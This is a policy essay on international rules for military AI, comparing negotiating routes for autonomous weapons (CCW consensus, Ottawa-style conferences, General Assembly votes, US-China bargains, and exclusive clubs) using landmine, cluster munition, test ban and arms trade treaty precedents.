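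An expert review is much less useful without a way to act on it, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has none. A review helps most when the rules are scheduled for revision soon afterward, as they were under the ozone treaty.

The incentives are harder to write into a text. Negotiators can create a fund or restrict trade, but they can't guarantee that an affordable substitute will exist. If an army wants autonomous drones because jamming keeps cutting its radio links, the obvious substitute is a drone controlled over a link that the enemy cannot jam. Fibre-optic cables already provide such a link over short distances. If unjammable links became cheap and reliable, they might do more to keep humans in control than another year of drafting, although they would not change the incentive for a government that wants autonomy because it is short of soldiers.

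The instrument on autonomous weapons that states are due to finish by 2028 could include a list of prohibited types, reporting requirements and fixed review dates, even if its first obligations are mild. Such clauses would make the text easy to strengthen later, and reluctant governments will notice this. The United States and Turkey have already objected to where talks on military AI might lead, and they may resist these clauses as firmly as they resist a prohibition.

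## Agreeing without every state

States that cannot persuade objectors to accept a strict text can write one without them. In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments that wanted stricter rules to a meeting in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and a conference in Oslo finished the treaty in less than three weeks.

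Unlike the CCW, the Oslo conference required full participants to first endorse a declaration in favour of a ban, and it allowed them to settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the mines that protect its anti-tank mines. It could have blocked the text in the CCW until it got these terms, but the other participants in Oslo refused them and the United States stayed out of the treaty.

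### Landmines and cluster munitions

The landmine convention, which 122 states signed in December 1997, bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and under 3,500 in 2013. The figure was back above 6,000 by 2024 because of new wars.

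Some states that never joined also changed their behaviour. The legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from about 50 to about a dozen. In 2014 President Obama gave up their use outside Korea. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty influenced outsiders, but its influence weakened when they or their allies needed the weapon.

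Norway copied the Canadian method to seek a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. In November 2006, CCW members declined to open negotiations on a ban, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin in May 2008. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by the Guardian, cites this ban as the example of states negotiating elsewhere after the CCW failed. Britain came to Dublin hoping to keep some of its cluster weapons, but in the last week of talks it agreed to give them all up after Prime Minister Gordon Brown intervened.

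Supporters made two concessions to win over countries like Britain. The treaty allows members to fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions. Its definition of cluster munitions also leaves out weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy enough, disarms itself when it fails, and can detect and attack a single target. A treaty written to protect civilians therefore favoured munitions that find their own targets, which gives some support to the American argument that autonomy can make weapons more precise.

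Large military powers later tried to adopt a weaker rule in the CCW. In 2011 the United States and others backed a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 convention, blocked it. They already had a strict treaty, so they could accept having no agreement in the CCW. This time the consensus rule helped the states that wanted stricter limits.

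The withdrawals since 2025 are the most serious evidence against this kind of treaty. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine convention, and all had left by late February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined. Under the convention, a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine announced a "suspension" instead, which the text does not provide for.

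These governments had accepted the ban when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely. The war in Ukraine made mines more valuable to them, and they faced a prisoner's dilemma in which they were holding back while their rival raced. Norway also borders Russia but kept the ban, so the threat did not force states to leave. A ban on autonomous weapons would face this pressure from the start, because armies already want these weapons for current wars.

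### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

A second way to overcome one state's objection is to move a finished text to a body that votes. States negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. India blocked the text in August 1996, arguing that the nuclear powers could still improve their arsenals under the treaty without explosions. Australia then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

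Nearly 180 states have ratified the test ban, but it has never taken effect. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors or research programmes, and nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The vote removed India's veto over adopting the text, but the clause on entry into force lets any of the 44 states stop the treaty from taking effect.

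Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly set off nuclear explosions between the treaty's adoption and the end of 2025. Governments had carried out more than 2,000 in the previous half-century. More than 300 stations already monitor for tests, which makes them hard to hide. The treaty explains only part of this decline, because the main nuclear powers had finished their planned tests by the summer of 1996.

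The Arms Trade Treaty followed a similar path but had a better clause on entry into force. It forbids governments to export arms that they know will be used for genocide or attacks on civilians, and requires them to assess the risks of other exports. The United States had agreed to the talks only if they ran by consensus, and on 28 March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. It needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, and did so in December 2014.

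| Treaty | How states adopted it | Status | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Assembly vote, after India blocked consensus | Nearly 180 ratifications, not in force | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Landmines, 1997 | Conference of supporters | About 160 parties, after five withdrawals | United States, China, Russia, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Conference of supporters | More than 110 parties, after one withdrawal | United States, China, Russia, India |
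| Arms trade, 2013 | Assembly vote, after three states blocked consensus | More than 115 parties | United States, Russia, India |

China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined in 2020. Governments that abstain or are outvoted can therefore join later, though the table gives little reason to expect this of the largest military powers. The United States signed the treaty but said in 2019 that it would not ratify it.

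Both of these Assembly votes adopted texts produced by consensus talks, including all the concessions negotiators had made to the objectors. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid this by bringing an earlier draft to the Assembly. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the 76 states that support negotiations based on the expert group's work were referring to versions from between May 2025 and the start of the group's last session on 31 August. The latest of those versions still contained the wording on reliability and ethics that states deleted that week. If the majority took the final report to New York instead, it would be defending the cuts that Russia and the United States had asked for.

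### The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General | Russia, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's elements | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |
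| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2024 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and the 2025 figures from its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

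The committee voted most recently on 29 October 2026. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among the nine states that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the newspaper that China's ambiguity is calculated, because China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

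States asked for more in 2026 than in 2023 and lost only one vote in favour, but voting for a resolution leaves each government free to ignore the treaty that follows. Other counts are a better guide to who might join. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign, has recorded 130 states expressing general support for a binding instrument. About 100 backed binding rules at the November conference, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), and 76 have supported negotiations on a particular text. A new treaty would probably start with closer to 76 members than 163.

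Such a treaty would also lack many of the countries that make advanced weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Japan reportedly wanted only a non-binding agreement in November, but all four had earlier joined both the landmine and cluster munitions bans. The United States joined neither. Whether those four would join this treaty may matter more to its early influence than another dozen signatures from countries without such weapons.

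### Proposals since the November conference

In November, states accepted a mandate only to "elaborate" an instrument, and several people have since called for a new process. Løvold wrote that governments serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Cyprus Mail reported that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider talks outside the UN framework. The ICRC said states "must find a way to deliver" on the October vote, according to Anews, but did not name a forum. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still puts her hopes in the CCW. She urged countries to start work as early as the following Monday, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

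None of these reports names a government that has offered to play Canada's part. A host has to pay for meetings, annoy Washington, and accept part of the blame if few important states come. Negotiating time is not the obstacle. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 30 days of negotiation spread over 2027 and 2028, while seven other countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The Oslo negotiations took less time than either proposal allows.

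The CCW also has its own little-known route, which Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended to governments before the conference. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. Seventy CCW parties support negotiations, so the proposal would pass if they all backed it.

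In practice the margin is small. Some of the 70 said they wanted negotiations "within the CCW" and may have assumed the usual consensus process. Under Article 8, a conference also adopts a protocol the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus in 1980. Russia would surely cite that provision. Supporters would have their conference by then, but they would have to win an argument about procedure before they could start on the substance.

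Russia's general objection is that the other routes undermine the CCW, as its delegate argued about the first Assembly resolution in 2023. The objection has some merit, since small delegations struggle to follow even one set of talks. It is less convincing from a government that then spent much of the November conference blocking the forum it wanted to protect.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

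The most powerful states can also make a bargain among themselves and let others join later. In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. More than 100 states joined later, but France and China refused and tested above ground for years afterwards.

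The first agreement of this kind on AI between the United States and China was a single sentence. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point.

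The United States and China could agree on this sentence because it required little of them. Neither government seems to have wanted software to decide on a nuclear strike, so this was close to an assurance game. The promise concerned who makes that decision, and it did not require either side to count, move or reveal any weapons. It also avoided the subject on which they disagreed most, the size of their arsenals. China had about 500 warheads and was building more, while the United States had 1,770 deployed, and formal talks on those numbers had stalled.

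The same features also leave gaps in the pledge. It covers the "decision" but does not mention the software that detects an attack, ranks the possible responses and shows a president how many minutes remain. A president could approve the software's recommendation in 30 seconds without breaking the pledge. The pledge also provides for no inspections, names no official to ask about a suspected breach, and does not include Russia or the other nuclear-armed states.

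American behaviour at the UN shows how much wording and forum matter. In December 2025 the full General Assembly adopted the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Yet the United States, Britain and France had made a promise close to what the Assembly asked in 2022, when they committed to keeping humans in control of the actions that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. They may have objected to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to being told what to do by states that have none.

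In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi went beyond the nuclear question by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump also ruled out slowing down, saying he was "not looking to open it up" while America led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

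A channel for warnings between the United States and China is useful if an AI system from one country starts attacking computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending a warning is also unsettled, and a company that has lost control of an agent will prefer a high one.

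The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the same week as the Geneva conference. Bessent described their understanding in a television interview the next day, which Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes at length. He gave three versions of it:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

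Suppose a general orders an attack on a town at dawn, and 500 drones spend the day choosing their own targets. That breaks the first version, because no human takes part in choosing the targets. It may break the second, depending on whether one strike counts as a "major" action. It complies with the third, because a human launched the operation. A written text would have forced the two governments to choose one version.

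China's account is broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". That wording does not mention military action. The Chinese record of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

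Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that America must stay ahead, which helps explain why he could announce it so easily. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In September his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The understanding does not appear to interfere with any of these plans.

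It may even have given Washington a reason to resist a treaty. Antena 3, citing the Guardian's report from Geneva, says the United States mentioned the Shenzhen talks on human control while hesitating to accept binding rules.

A bargain between these two governments could achieve much more on training. Their countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a limit that bound only them would cover most training. They could start, as in 1963, with activities that each can already observe in the other country, such as building large data centres.

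### A strict club that grows

If an international organisation admits every state at the start, every state helps set its terms. In 1998 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom therefore argued that a few states wanting deep cooperation should begin with strict rules and admit others later, as those states come round to the same view. The European Union has grown more or less in this way. Six countries founded its predecessor, and applicants have to accept the law that earlier members made.

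The five-state example shows why the order can matter. States A, B and C set up a club with strictness 7, which covers 20 percent of the activity and is worth 140. D would accept a strictness of at most 4 and E at most 1. Each loses one unit for every step above its limit, so D would lose 3 units by joining and E would lose 6. Suppose the club denies outsiders something valuable, so that each outsider loses one unit for every five percent of the activity inside the club.

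A state excluded from the original club loses 4 units. That is enough to bring in D, but E prefers to stay out. Once D has joined, the club covers half the activity, and an excluded state loses 10 units. E is then better off joining, and a rule with strictness 7 covers all five states, for a value of 700. Under consensus, the same states would have produced a text with a value of 100.

The example leaves out retaliation. E has half the activity, so if it shut the club's members out in return, each of them would lose 10 units too and would have to value the rule at more than that. European governments face a similar calculation when deciding whether to impose an AI rule on American companies, where the likely retaliation is tariffs.

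Several proposals apply the idea to AI. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international body should certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common standard. Members would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries specialised chips. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that join them, and use chip controls to stop others from undercutting the rules.

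Two proposals from 2025 differ on which countries should start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would cap training runs and monitor large collections of chips. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, proposes that medium-sized countries begin without the superpowers and bring them in later.

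Some states might try the second plan, but they would struggle to induce others to comply. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply machines, chips and materials that no AI developer can do without, so in theory such a club could put pressure on even the United States. But ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say over who may buy them, and three of the four suppliers rely on American troops for their defence. They seem unlikely to withhold chips from the United States to enforce a limit on training.

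The United States could form an effective club immediately, and in a sense it already has. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others. The group has much of the leverage that these proposals need, but the declaration sets no limit on what members may build.

American chip policy towards China does not work as an inducement either. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions do not depend on how safely Chinese companies behave, so China cannot escape them by accepting a safety rule. To make chips an incentive, Washington would have to promise to sell them to China if it complied, and so give up part of its lead.

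### Which red lines suit which route

The right route depends mainly on who has to comply for the rule to do any good.

| Candidate | Most suitable route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | A bargain among nuclear-armed states, starting with the largest | Almost nothing to check |
| Weapons that target people | A treaty among willing states, by conference or Assembly vote | The main users stay out |
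| Mass surveillance and social scoring | A treaty among willing states | The most determined users stay out |
| Undisclosed impersonation | A club that makes disclosure a condition of access to its market | Fraudsters and intelligence services do not need access |
| Self-replication and resistance to shutdown | A bargain between the United States and China, then wider membership | Needs both governments to believe in the danger |
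| Help with biological weapons | The same bargain, then a club that ties chip supply to safeguards | Models that are already public |

Treaties without the largest powers suit harms that add up across states, such as the harms of social scoring. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, states outside it could still use them against members. But the treaty could stop members from supplying parts, and it might make banks and allies uneasy about the weapons, as the landmine ban did.

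A ban on undisclosed impersonation may hardly need a treaty at first. The EU's transparency rule already applies to foreign companies that want European customers. If a few other large markets copied it, most honest firms would probably find it cheaper to disclose everywhere than to run two versions of a product.

Agreeing without every state doesn't help with a weakest-link problem. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, held at the end of November 2026. The conference still asked them to keep AI-assisted nuclear systems under human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, said the meeting had already influenced nuclear powers, and pointed to British and French measures for people harmed by their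 old nuclear tests. Those measures matter to the victims, but they don't affect whether humans control nuclear weapons.

### Legitimacy

A rule written by a few states raises a problem of consent if other states have to follow it. An agreement between the United States and China is easiest to defend when it restrains only those two countries. If they agreed to cap every country's training runs at a level both had already passed, the cap would look much like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which developing countries already mention with suspicion when they hear the word "safety". Denying chips to non-members would raise the same suspicion, because a poor country with no laboratory to regulate could still lose access to chips. The ozone treaty, which combines trade restrictions with a fund for developing countries, suggests a partial answer, though someone would have to pay for a similar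 fund.

The CCW, which works by consensus, also has a legitimacy problem. More than 60 UN members do not belong to it, and several of them were excluded from the room during the November talks. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest, according to Antena 3. Egypt has an equal vote in the General Assembly and could attend a conference called under Article 8.

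A government that wants the Assembly to make rules on AI by vote has to expect some that it dislikes, because the losing side changes with the subject. Western governments mostly favoured a vote on autonomous weapons in October, but they were outvoted in November, when another committee approved Russia's resolution on civilian AI. According to CNews, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored that resolution.
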